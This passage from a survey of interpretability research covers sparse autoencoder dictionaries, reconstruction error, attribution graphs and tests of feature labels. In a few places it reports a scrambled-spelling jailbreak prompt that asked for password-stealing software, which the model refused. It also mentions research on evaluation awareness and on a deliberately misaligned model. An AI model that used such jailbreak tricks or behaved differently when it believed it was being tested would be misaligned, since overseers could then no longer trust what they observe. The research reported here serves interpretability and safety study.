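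In Llama 3.1 8B, the dominant direction accounts for 97% of the variance, but only 3% when the first token of each text is excluded. Dictionaries for this model reconstruct the direction with about 60 features that are active almost exclusively on that first token. In a text of 1,000 tokens, each of these features would have a density of about one in a thousand. Weighting by frequency would therefore give them almost no weight, while weighting by variance would make them outweigh almost everything else in the dictionary.

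*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) includes a small real example in which the result for the same features depends on how they are weighted. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. Munigety trained a dictionary of 1,024 features on 2,000 of these prompts and selected the 15 that responded most selectively to particular names.

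Those 15 features make up 1.5% of the dictionary and explain 31% of the variance at the last token, compared with 99.7% for the full dictionary. Removing all of them reduced the model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one by about 10%, but the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly. Munigety concludes that the model has other ways to reach the answer. The study covers one simple task and a dictionary trained only on that task, so the exact figures won't apply to ordinary text.

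In the same experiment, removing a single name feature reduced the preference for the right name by an average of 0.67 points, out of a normal margin of about 3.7, on prompts where that name was the answer. Removing it had almost no effect on other prompts, so an average over all the prompts would make each feature look much less important than it is when its name is the answer.

#### Weighting by the effect of removal

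Switching features off is the most direct test of what a model depends on, and the features that matter most in this test are often not the ones that activate most strongly. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) switched off features in a chat version of Gemma 2 9B on questions it had answered correctly. The model still gave the exact answer 92% of the time without the ten features that had the highest average activations, but only 51% of the time without the ten that had the most estimated influence on the answer. It still got 98% of the answers right when they switched off many of the least influential features, as many as half the number active on the last token. A frequency-weighted score would count every activation of these low-influence features in full.

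No statistic based only on ordinary activations and outputs can fully solve this problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proved that such data generally don't determine what an intervention will do. Two models could behave identically on every activation that ordinary text produces and still respond differently when someone changes the activations in a direction in which ordinary text never moves them.

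They therefore estimate the effect from the model's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations:

effect ≈ E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

H is the model's activations, Δ(H) is the change in them when the feature is removed, and ∇F(H) is the gradient of the output. The product of Δ(H) and ∇F(H) has to be calculated for each token and then averaged. Multiplying their separate averages gives the wrong result, and the error is largest for rare features. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a thousand with a strength of 10, and the output's sensitivity to it is 2 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere. The average effect has a size of 0.001 × 10 × 2 = 0.02. Multiplying the average strength of 0.01 by the average sensitivity of 0.002 would give 0.00002, which is a thousand times too small.

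Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with Gemma 2 9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first had almost no effect on the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%. Yet removing the first feature changed the activations four times as much. They chose this example after the main analysis, but the broader results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and dictionaries, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of the cases where removal had an effect. Predictions from a linear fit to the feature's activations were correct in only 17% to 35% of them.

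Interpretability may also be related to how much a feature affects the output, which would bias any weighted share. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* reports that features which clearly capture a pattern in the input seldom also have a clear effect on the output. If they also tended to have smaller effects, the features that pass ordinary labelling tests would make up a smaller share when weighted by the effect of removing them than when all features are counted equally. But the study's output score measures whether an effect is understandable, not how large it is.

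#### When removal gives the wrong answer

Removing features one at a time can also overstate their importance, because features sometimes cancel each other out. Delisle and Tan found that many dictionaries rebuild the dominant direction from several features that point mostly in other directions. Suppose a dictionary rebuilds a signal of length a from two features whose directions each have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with it. Each feature needs an activation of 5a, and the parts that point elsewhere cancel. Removing one feature leaves a squared error of 25a², but removing both leaves only a², so each feature measured alone appears 25 times as important as the two together.

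In the ten models, the features that rebuild the dominant direction this way made up about 1% of live features but accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total removal effect. They also varied between training runs. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features with the largest removal effects had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. But when Delisle and Tan replaced each of a feature's positive activations with another positive value from the same feature, rather than zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 had a match.

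These features can make a dictionary look less interpretable than it is. Delisle and Tan labelled the 100 features whose removal had the largest effect in each of eight models, then tested whether the labels predicted the features' activity. For Pythia 1.4B, the labels scored 0.55 when one language model wrote them and another tested them, and 0.67 when the two swapped roles. Guessing gives 0.5. When they trained a new dictionary with the dominant direction removed and handled separately, the labels for its top 100 features scored 0.73 and 0.74. Scores also rose for GPT-2, the other two Pythia models and Qwen 2.5 7B, but fell for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

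A removal-weighted share therefore needs a check for this kind of cancellation before it is treated as a measure of understanding. For an existing dictionary, Delisle and Tan suggest excluding features aligned with the dominant direction from the importance ranking. In the nine models for which they give figures, this excluded between 0.7% and 3.9% of live features, and at least 77% of the new top 50 had a match in another run. A summary that did this would have to list the excluded features separately, because the model still uses the direction they reconstruct.

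## How much of the model's activity is in no feature at all?

All the weightings so far compare features with one another, so none of them counts reconstruction error. A dictionary with a perfect label for every feature would score 100% under any of them, even if it missed half of what the model represents. Researchers have to measure the missing part separately, and they do so in several ways. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists the quantities that different papers call "dark matter" and warns that they aren't interchangeable estimates of one unexplained fraction.

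### Two measures of the error

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the dictionary's error with the error of a trivial guess:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is again the real activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and x̄ is the average activation. FVU is 0 when the reconstruction is perfect and 1 when the dictionary does no better than always predicting the average.

The second measure is the added loss. Researchers run the model, replace the activations at one layer with x̂, and let the later layers finish the computation. They then measure how much worse the model predicts the next token:

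ΔL = L(x̂) − L(x)

L is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. An added loss of 0.1 means this probability falls by about 10% on a typical token.

A dictionary can have a small FVU but a large added loss, because FVU depends only on the size of the error, while the added loss depends on how the error affects later layers. Suppose a model uses a direction that holds 0.1% of the variance to track whether a bracket is still open. If the dictionary captured none of this direction, its FVU would rise by only 0.001, but the model might stop closing brackets.

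Reconstruction errors seem to fall in directions that matter to the model's output. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, describe earlier work by Wes Gurnee, who found that these errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. Later researchers found no such gap when they replaced the random changes with changes along the difference between two real activations. This may be because reconstruction errors resemble changes of content more than noise.

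The effect of the error on loss also depends on where it occurs. McDougall and colleagues found that Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries had roughly the same FVU for the residual stream, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs, but the added loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. This makes sense, since each attention or feed-forward output is only one of the terms summed in the residual stream.

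The two measures can rank dictionaries in opposite orders. *ReSAE* (2026) trains dictionaries on what remains of the activations after subtracting a linear prediction of them. On Pythia 1.4B, these dictionaries explained less variance than ordinary ones but better preserved the model's predictions when the researchers replaced several layers at once.

#### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

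FVU is least informative in models with massive activations. Delisle and Tan found that dictionaries reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so that it contributes less than 0.3% of the total error. Almost all the error therefore falls on the remaining variance, which they call content variance. If w₁ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, then

FVU_content / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

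The dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B explain 99.96% of the variance but leave 33% of the content variance unexplained, about 890 times the reported unexplained share. Across the models tested, standard dictionaries with 64 active features left between 12% and 33% of the content variance unexplained. Handling the dominant direction separately cut this error by a third for Qwen but by less than 5% for the other models, so most of the error has some other cause.

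### OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary

The best-known measurement of added loss comes from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million features on a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the reconstruction, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

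The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, the fraction of loss recovered:

recovered = (L_zero − L(x̂)) / (L_zero − L(x))

L_zero is the loss when every activation in the layer is set to zero. This makes the model perform very badly, so almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. For example, if the normal loss were 2 and the loss with zeros were 12, a score of 98.2% would leave an added loss of 0.18. Large language models improve slowly with compute, so a difference of about that size can separate models with very different training budgets. Gao and colleagues proposed the compute comparison for this reason.

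A dictionary could capture most of what GPT-4 does and still only match a model trained with 10% of the compute, because the last improvements in a model's loss take most of the compute. The 10% figure therefore doesn't mean that 90% of GPT-4's computation was missing from the dictionary. The result also covers only one layer and dates from 2024.

Adding features reduces the error, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the normalised error (the same quantity as FVU) of their GPT-4 dictionaries, with n features of which k are active on each token:

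L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

Here L is the normalised error, n is the number of features, and the Greek letters are fitted constants. The second term does not depend on n, so adding features cannot reduce it. With the fitted values ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085, this term is about 20% of the variance for k = 32 and 18% for k = 128. At 16 million features and k = 32, the first term adds about another 10%. According to the formula, halving the first term would take about 70 times as many features, or more than a billion.

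These are extrapolations from a fitted curve. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected the error to have a floor, and they suggest the activations may contain another kind of structure, or plain noise, that sparse features can't capture efficiently. They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

### Newer figures

Later results mostly use other measures. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million features had a normalised error of 21.7%, with 235 features active per token. For a small research model with 18 layers, a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of 11.5%.

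They also ran a much harsher test on the small model, replacing the feed-forward outputs in every layer at once, so that errors in early layers affected the input to later ones. The altered model's top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

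| Dictionary | Year | What it reconstructs | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, up to 34 million features | 2024 | One layer's activations | At most 35% of variance |
| GPT-4, 16 million features | 2024 | One layer's activations | Loss of a model trained with 10% of the compute |
| 18-layer research model, 10 million features | 2025 | All feed-forward outputs | 11.5% normalised error; a different top token on half of the test prompts |
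| Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features | 2025 | All feed-forward outputs | 21.7% normalised error |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2026 | One layer's activations | 0.04% of all variance, 33% of content variance |

The rows use different models, activations and measures, so they don't show a trend over time. But they suggest that an unexplained share of 10% to 35% is typical when no dominant direction hides it.

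### What the error consists of

If the error were random noise, leaving it out of a summary would do little harm. Engels and colleagues tested how much structure it has, using several hundred dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors and fitted a matrix that predicts the error from the original activation. They then tested it on vectors that they hadn't used for the fit. This divides the error into two parts:

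x − x̂ = Bx + remainder

Bx is the linear error, which the matrix B predicts, and the remainder is the nonlinear error.

A missing feature should show up in the linear part of the error. If a dictionary has no feature for the direction of some unit vector d, the error includes the activation x's whole component along d, (x · d)d, which a matrix can compute exactly from x. A feature that switches on when it shouldn't makes the error jump at a threshold, and no matrix can reproduce that jump.

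About half of the error vector was linearly predictable, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. The size of the error was even easier to predict, with a linear formula accounting for 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length. Reconstructions come out slightly too short, by about 10% in Gemma Scope, but this does not fully explain why the error is predictable. If it did, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, and the cosine similarity between them was only around 0.5.

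As dictionaries grew with L0 held fixed, the linear error in the middle layers of the Gemma models shrank, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. Engels and colleagues infer that the features a larger dictionary would add are mostly in the linear part. If the pattern continues, the nonlinear error will remain however many features researchers add, which would help to explain OpenAI's floor. But in some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew.

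They also trained a new dictionary on each part, starting from one dictionary in which the two parts were about equally large. The dictionary for the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its labels were about five percentage points less accurate. These differences are consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer undiscovered features, but they are too small to show that it contains none.

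When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error had limited success. A better method of choosing which features to switch on lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Dictionaries for the components that feed into the layer could predict between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error.

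Tokens that a small dictionary reconstructed badly were mostly the ones that larger dictionaries reconstructed badly too. An average FVU therefore doesn't show that some passages are covered much less well than others, and a bigger dictionary won't necessarily cover the worst ones well.

Predicting the error is far from understanding it. For Gemma 2 9B, the matrix B has almost 13 million entries, and nobody has labelled what they represent. Engels and colleagues suggest giving dictionaries a separate channel for dense information, much as Sun and colleagues recommend for dense features.

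### Error nodes in attribution graphs

FVU is an average over many texts, so it can't show whether the error mattered for a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues address this with attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrived at its next token on one prompt. A graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and its edges show how much each node contributes to later ones.

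The researchers add an error node wherever the transcoder's reconstruction differs from the real feed-forward output. The node contains the difference, so the graph's calculations reproduce the model's output exactly on the prompt being studied. An error node feeds into later nodes but has no inputs of its own, so a path traced back from the answer stops when it reaches one.

Two scores measure how often this happens. The calculation first takes the absolute value of every edge and scales each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence of one node on another, along paths of every length, is an entry of

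B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) gives clear definitions of the scores. The completeness score takes the share of each node's input that comes from nodes other than errors, and averages these shares with more weight on nodes that influence the answer more. The replacement score is the share of the influence from the prompt to the answer that travels along paths with no error node anywhere on them.

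The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because gaps compound along a path. Suppose the answer gets 80% of its input from one feature, that feature gets 80% from an earlier feature, and the earlier feature gets 80% from the prompt, with errors supplying the rest at each step. The completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost as high at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. Separate transcoders tend to produce longer chains of features, so errors can enter at more points.

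Full graphs are too large to read, so researchers prune them. Counting the removed nodes as errors shows how much explanation the pruning costs. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the results were:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

More recent transcoders still leave a substantial gap. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares four designs. One of them, with 289 features active per token, had a replacement score of 0.578 and a completeness score of 0.889. The design the paper proposes scored highest on both measures, and its replacement score was 0.04 higher than that of a per-layer version with the same number of active features.

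A high replacement score doesn't prove that anyone understands the model, however. A JumpReLU design in the same comparison had the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score, which the paper attributes to the design having 452 active features per token and therefore more paths. In the extreme case, a graph can use the model's own neurons and have no error nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a replacement score of 1.0 for the full set of neurons, although researchers adopted dictionaries to avoid using neurons as units. The score is only meaningful alongside the number of active features and evidence that someone can interpret them.

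#### When the graph explains nothing

The gap can also be much larger than average on a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for password-stealing software, with its capitals and spelling scrambled to get past the model's safeguards. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They note that the prompt is unlike typical text, and that a dictionary is likely to reconstruct activations poorly on such text.

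Some of the computation doesn't appear in the graph even as an error, because the method takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine where each token gets information from. In one example, the model answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for the text after "(B)" on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Such a graph could have a high replacement score and still omit the step a reader wants explained.

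Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimate that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they say, it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is an informal judgement by the method's developers, and error nodes are only one reason for the failures.

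A missing feature can make a result ambiguous. In its study of rhyming poems, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports finding features for a planned rhyme before the model began the line in about half of the poems. In the other half, either the model wasn't planning or the dictionary had no feature for the planned word, and the graphs couldn't show which.

### How many features are missing?

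Templeton and colleagues tested their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries for such gaps. They gave the model a prompt naming a concept, took the five features most active on the last token, and had Sonnet label them. A person then judged whether any label specifically identified the concept. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the dictionary of 34 million features. Some of the other boroughs may have had features that ranked below the top five or had poor labels.

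Whether a concept had a feature depended largely on how common it was. The researchers checked 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary with N live features was more likely than not to include a concept that occurred at least about once in N tokens. The largest dictionary had 12 million live features, so it would tend to miss concepts that occur less than about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

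Missing features for rare concepts barely raise the FVU. If a concept occurs on one token in a billion, even losing the whole activation on that token would typically raise the FVU by only about a billionth. A million such concepts would add about 0.1%. A dictionary could therefore reconstruct activations almost perfectly on average while lacking features for a huge number of rare concepts.

A combination of features can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. The reconstruction can then contain the information even though no feature is labelled "New York City".

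"Scaling Monosemanticity" gives no estimate of the total number of features in Sonnet and leaves open whether counting them is even the right approach. But it says the number found was quite likely orders of magnitude short of the total. It also says that finding all the features in every layer with its methods would take much more compute than training the model did.

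## Is a feature understood once its label passes?

A label passes when a scorer can use it to sort a small set of excerpts, which is much easier than predicting the feature's activity on ordinary text. The most direct way to measure the difference is to replace the dictionary's encoder, the part that computes which features are active, with a language model that predicts this from the labels alone. If the labels captured everything about when the features activate, the model being studied would behave almost exactly as it does with the original encoder.

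### Replacing the encoder with labels

EleutherAI tried this with a dictionary of about 131,000 features for layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, about 50 of which are active on each token. In early trials, replacing the whole encoder almost completely destroyed the model's performance. The researchers therefore worked on three separate tasks: finding the active features, ruling out the inactive ones and predicting how strongly the active ones activate.

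For the first two tasks, Llama 3.1 8B read a 32-token passage and a feature's label, then judged whether the feature was active on the last token. It did this for all active features and 1,000 randomly chosen inactive ones. It ruled out about 90% of the inactive features but found fewer than half of the active ones. The researchers then tried several variations.

| Who predicted, and from what | Active features found |
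|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, labels based on the strongest examples | 34% |
| The same, after extra training on the task | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, labels based on the whole activation range | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also given each label's detection score | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also given each label's fuzzing score | 58% |

Giving the small model the labels' scores helped more than replacing it with one almost nine times its size, presumably because the scores indicated which labels were reliable.

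Ruling out 90% of inactive features is far from enough, because almost every feature is inactive on any given token. A 10% error rate on about 131,000 inactive features produces about 13,100 false positives. With 42% of the 50 active features found, only about one in 600 of the features marked as active would really be active. In the test itself, the share was about one in six, because each passage included just 1,000 inactive features. EleutherAI estimates that labels would need to rule out 99.9% to 99.99% of inactive features, leaving 131 to 13 false positives per token. Counting only predictions with confidence above 99.9% didn't solve the problem, as about 170 features still counted as active and the truly active ones were hardly ever among them.

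The labels were also poor guides to how strongly a feature activated. When the model rated each active feature from 0 to 9, its ratings correlated with the real activations at only 0.16 to 0.21, which accounts for at most about 4% of the variation.

To measure the effect on Gemma's predictions, the researchers made the task easier by ensuring that every feature identified from the labels was truly active and kept its true strength. The result depended heavily on which features were missed. Keeping only the strongest 20% of the active features, about ten per token, changed the predictions by an amount of the same order as the dictionary's own reconstruction error. But when some of the strongest features were missed, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions could exceed 10, even with more than half of the active features identified. A divergence of 10 means that tokens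 became about 22,000 times less likely, on a geometric average weighted by the original model's probabilities.

#### A complete replacement in a smaller model

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) carried out the full replacement in one layer of Pythia 160M, using a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token. Llama 3 8B predicted every feature's activation from its label, which took 327 million predictions for 10,000 tokens of text.

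The raw predictions ruled out only about 80% of inactive features, which implies some 6,500 false positives per token. Paulo and Belrose therefore recalibrated them so that each feature's predicted activations had the same distribution as its real ones. For example, if a feature is active on one token in a thousand, only the highest thousandth of its predictions stay above zero. This removed most of the false positives but also many correct predictions.

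Even after recalibration, the model did about as well as it would with the layer's output set to zero. Its loss matched that of a Pythia model trained on 10% to 15% of the data, whereas the transcoder with its real encoder matched one trained on 25%. Without recalibration, using labels to replace even a fifth of the features ruined the model's performance. An idealised calibration that used the real distribution of activations did better than zeroing the layer. The researchers expected a larger calibration sample to come close to this result, but they couldn't afford one.

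High-scoring labels did better in both experiments. In Pythia, replacing the best-scoring features first did less damage than replacing the same number at random. The scores therefore measure something real, but a high score on a balanced test still falls far short of the accuracy this task requires.

The models that made the predictions date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so repeating the test today might give considerably better results. But a stronger model would still have only the label to work from, so for any given text it would make the same prediction for two features with the same label.

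Labels can also be useful without being precise enough to replace the encoder. Someone studying a passage normally gets the list of active features from the encoder and uses the labels only to interpret it, so the 13,000 false positives never arise. A label such as "legal language" can give a reader a roughly correct idea of a feature even if nobody could use it to predict exactly which tokens activate that feature. Whether this partial understanding is enough for overseeing a model is a separate question.

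### Describing the whole activation instead

In a later paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to explain activations without feature labels. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in a few short paragraphs, and another to rebuild the vector from that description alone. They did this for one layer each of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

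The descriptions recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, up from 30% to 40% at the start of training, when they were modelled on summaries of the preceding text. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the recovery only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning rather than in a private code. The result isn't directly comparable with the label experiments because the two models had been trained together.

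The descriptions still contained many false statements about the text, and these did not become less common as the reconstruction improved. For instance, one description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements about general themes were more reliable than statements about specific details.

The descriptions were still useful. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. AI agents given the method were also better than those without it at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. These results are good evidence that an imprecise description can help an investigation if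 investigators check what it suggests.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstructing an activation from a description does not prove that the description is correct. A sentence may contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Their main example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. References to testing in the descriptions became less common when researchers made the prompts more realistic. This is consistent with the activations representing a belief that the model is being tested, but also with them representing artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting.

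Feature labels have the same weakness. If artificial-looking prompts and tests nearly always occur together in the sample, the labels "the model is being tested" and "artificial-looking prompt" will get nearly the same score. Šekrst and Geld point out that the stronger check is an intervention whose outcome doesn't depend on the explanation. When researchers replaced a "Texas" feature with a "California" feature, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its answer about the capital of the state containing Dallas from Austin to Sacramento. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar check by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description and pushing the model's activations in the corresponding direction. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

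### Good scores from random models

The DECODE study found that a rule based only on scores passes many features that experts consider incoherent. Scores can also be high when a model has learned nothing, as Gerasimov and colleagues showed using a GPT-2 with random weights. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the ordinary models with three randomised versions: one with the weights it had before training, one with all its weights replaced by random numbers, and one that kept only its learned token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.

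They labelled 100 features from each dictionary and tested the labels by fuzzing. The scores for trained and randomised models were similar, and in Pythia 6.9B their curves overlap across the layers. But a control scored near chance. It gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the model's input did not show when a word was repeated.

The control suggests where the good scores come from. In a randomised model, the word "trainers" still enters as the same vector each time, and the random weights turn it into similar activations each time. A dictionary can therefore learn a feature for "trainers", and an explainer can label it easily. More generally, suppose an input x is a mixture of a few active components z along the directions in a matrix D, so that x = Dz. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

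Wx = (WD)z

which is a mixture of the same components along new directions. A random layer can thus preserve sparse structure that was already in the text. Heap and colleagues' experiments with artificial data suggest that random networks may even increase it, and they leave open which effect matters more.

Trained and random features did differ in how many distinct tokens activate them. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, here the spread of a feature's activity over different tokens. Entropy rose from early to late layers in trained models, but in randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Random features that responded to a wider variety of tokens tended to have worse labels, whereas some trained features responded to many different tokens and still had good labels. Those trained features are the best evidence of having found something the model learned,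 but an average score doesn't show how many there are.

Heap and colleagues explicitly don't conclude that the features of trained models are meaningless. A test that gives similar scores to trained and random models can't show whether the trained model's features are better. The result also varies with model size. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

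### Good scores from partly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they trained ordinary dictionaries of 73,728 features and three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** each feature's decoder direction stays at its random starting value.
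- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that switch features on stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from each dictionary and tested every label on 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages. The ordinary dictionary, a BatchTopK design, averaged 0.90. The soft-frozen version scored 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures). It also matched or nearly matched the ordinary dictionary on tests of whether single features identify a concept and whether changing features can edit a fact.

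The comparison is less damaging than the term "random baseline" suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point still has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and training can point that component anywhere. The soft-frozen dictionary also has a fully trained encoder. Label tests depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so freezing the encoder is the more relevant check. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, which is much worse than the ordinary dictionary but still a lot for features with random triggers.

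Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Here too, the dictionaries reconstructed the data well but missed rare features, though in a simplified setting where features occur independently.

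Like Heap and colleagues, they present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against SAEs. If a new design clearly beat the restricted dictionaries, that would be better evidence that it had learned real features than a high score alone.

### One label for 101 features

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* measures how often features share a label, using 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labelled for an earlier study. The experts used 235 distinct labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They gave the label "Plural nouns" to 101 features.

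The loss can be measured in bits. Picking out one of 722 equally likely features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. If n_a features share label a, the uncertainty that remains after reading a label is, on average,

H = Σ_a (n_a / 722) log₂ n_a

This comes to 2.85 bits, the same as choosing among about seven equally likely features. The labels therefore give about 70% of the information needed to identify a feature.

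Detection tests can't reveal the problem because they compare each label with the activity of only one feature at a time. "Plural nouns" could score well for all 101 features even if some respond mainly in algebra and others in several languages. The experts recorded these distinctions in separate notes. The shared label also helps explain the false positives in the simulation experiments. On a passage full of plural nouns, a model given only the labels has no basis for marking some of these features active and others inactive.

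The exact percentages probably don't apply to whole dictionaries. The most common labels mostly concern singular and plural forms or gender, so the 101 features are hardly a random sample. They also come from 18 places in two models, and a model may well represent plurals at several layers. But some features within a single dictionary do share a label. For example, ten from one location were all labelled "she". The paper predicts that language models would reuse labels even more than the experts did, but it doesn't test this.

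### Features that miss text like their own examples

Suppose a feature's strongest examples are all about watermelons. A scorer given the label "watermelons" will recognise those examples and reject random excerpts, few of which mention the fruit. The score will be high even if the feature stays off for half of all passages about watermelons, because the test is unlikely to include the passages the feature misses.

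Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such omissions without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 examples that activate a feature and asked for ten new passages with the same characteristics. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They measured sensitivity in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B.

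Most features did well, but some with high-scoring labels did not. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 (2%) that activated on a fifth or fewer. Feature absorption is one known cause of these failures.

Some generated passages may have failed to activate a feature because they were poor imitations of its real examples. To check, people compared passages with those examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for passages that had activated the feature. One of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated.

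However, the estimate covers a selected group of features. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features but kept only 2,061, because each had to have 15 examples from 2 million tokens and remain active when the researchers shortened the text. This excludes rare features and those that need a long context. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from an average of 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Larger dictionaries may have better labels on average but also more features that activate on only part of what their labels describe.

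### The same meaning in another language or script

A label can also apply to fewer inputs than its wording suggests. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Converting a sentence between alphabets changes its letters but not its words or meaning, so a feature for a topic should respond equally to both versions.

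Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and the two forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases checked by native speakers. The features came from Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for Gemma 3 27B. Karne included a feature only if it activated on both the English original of a sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and its Neuronpedia label described a topic or meaning. The table shows how often these features failed to activate on other versions of the same sentence.

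| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
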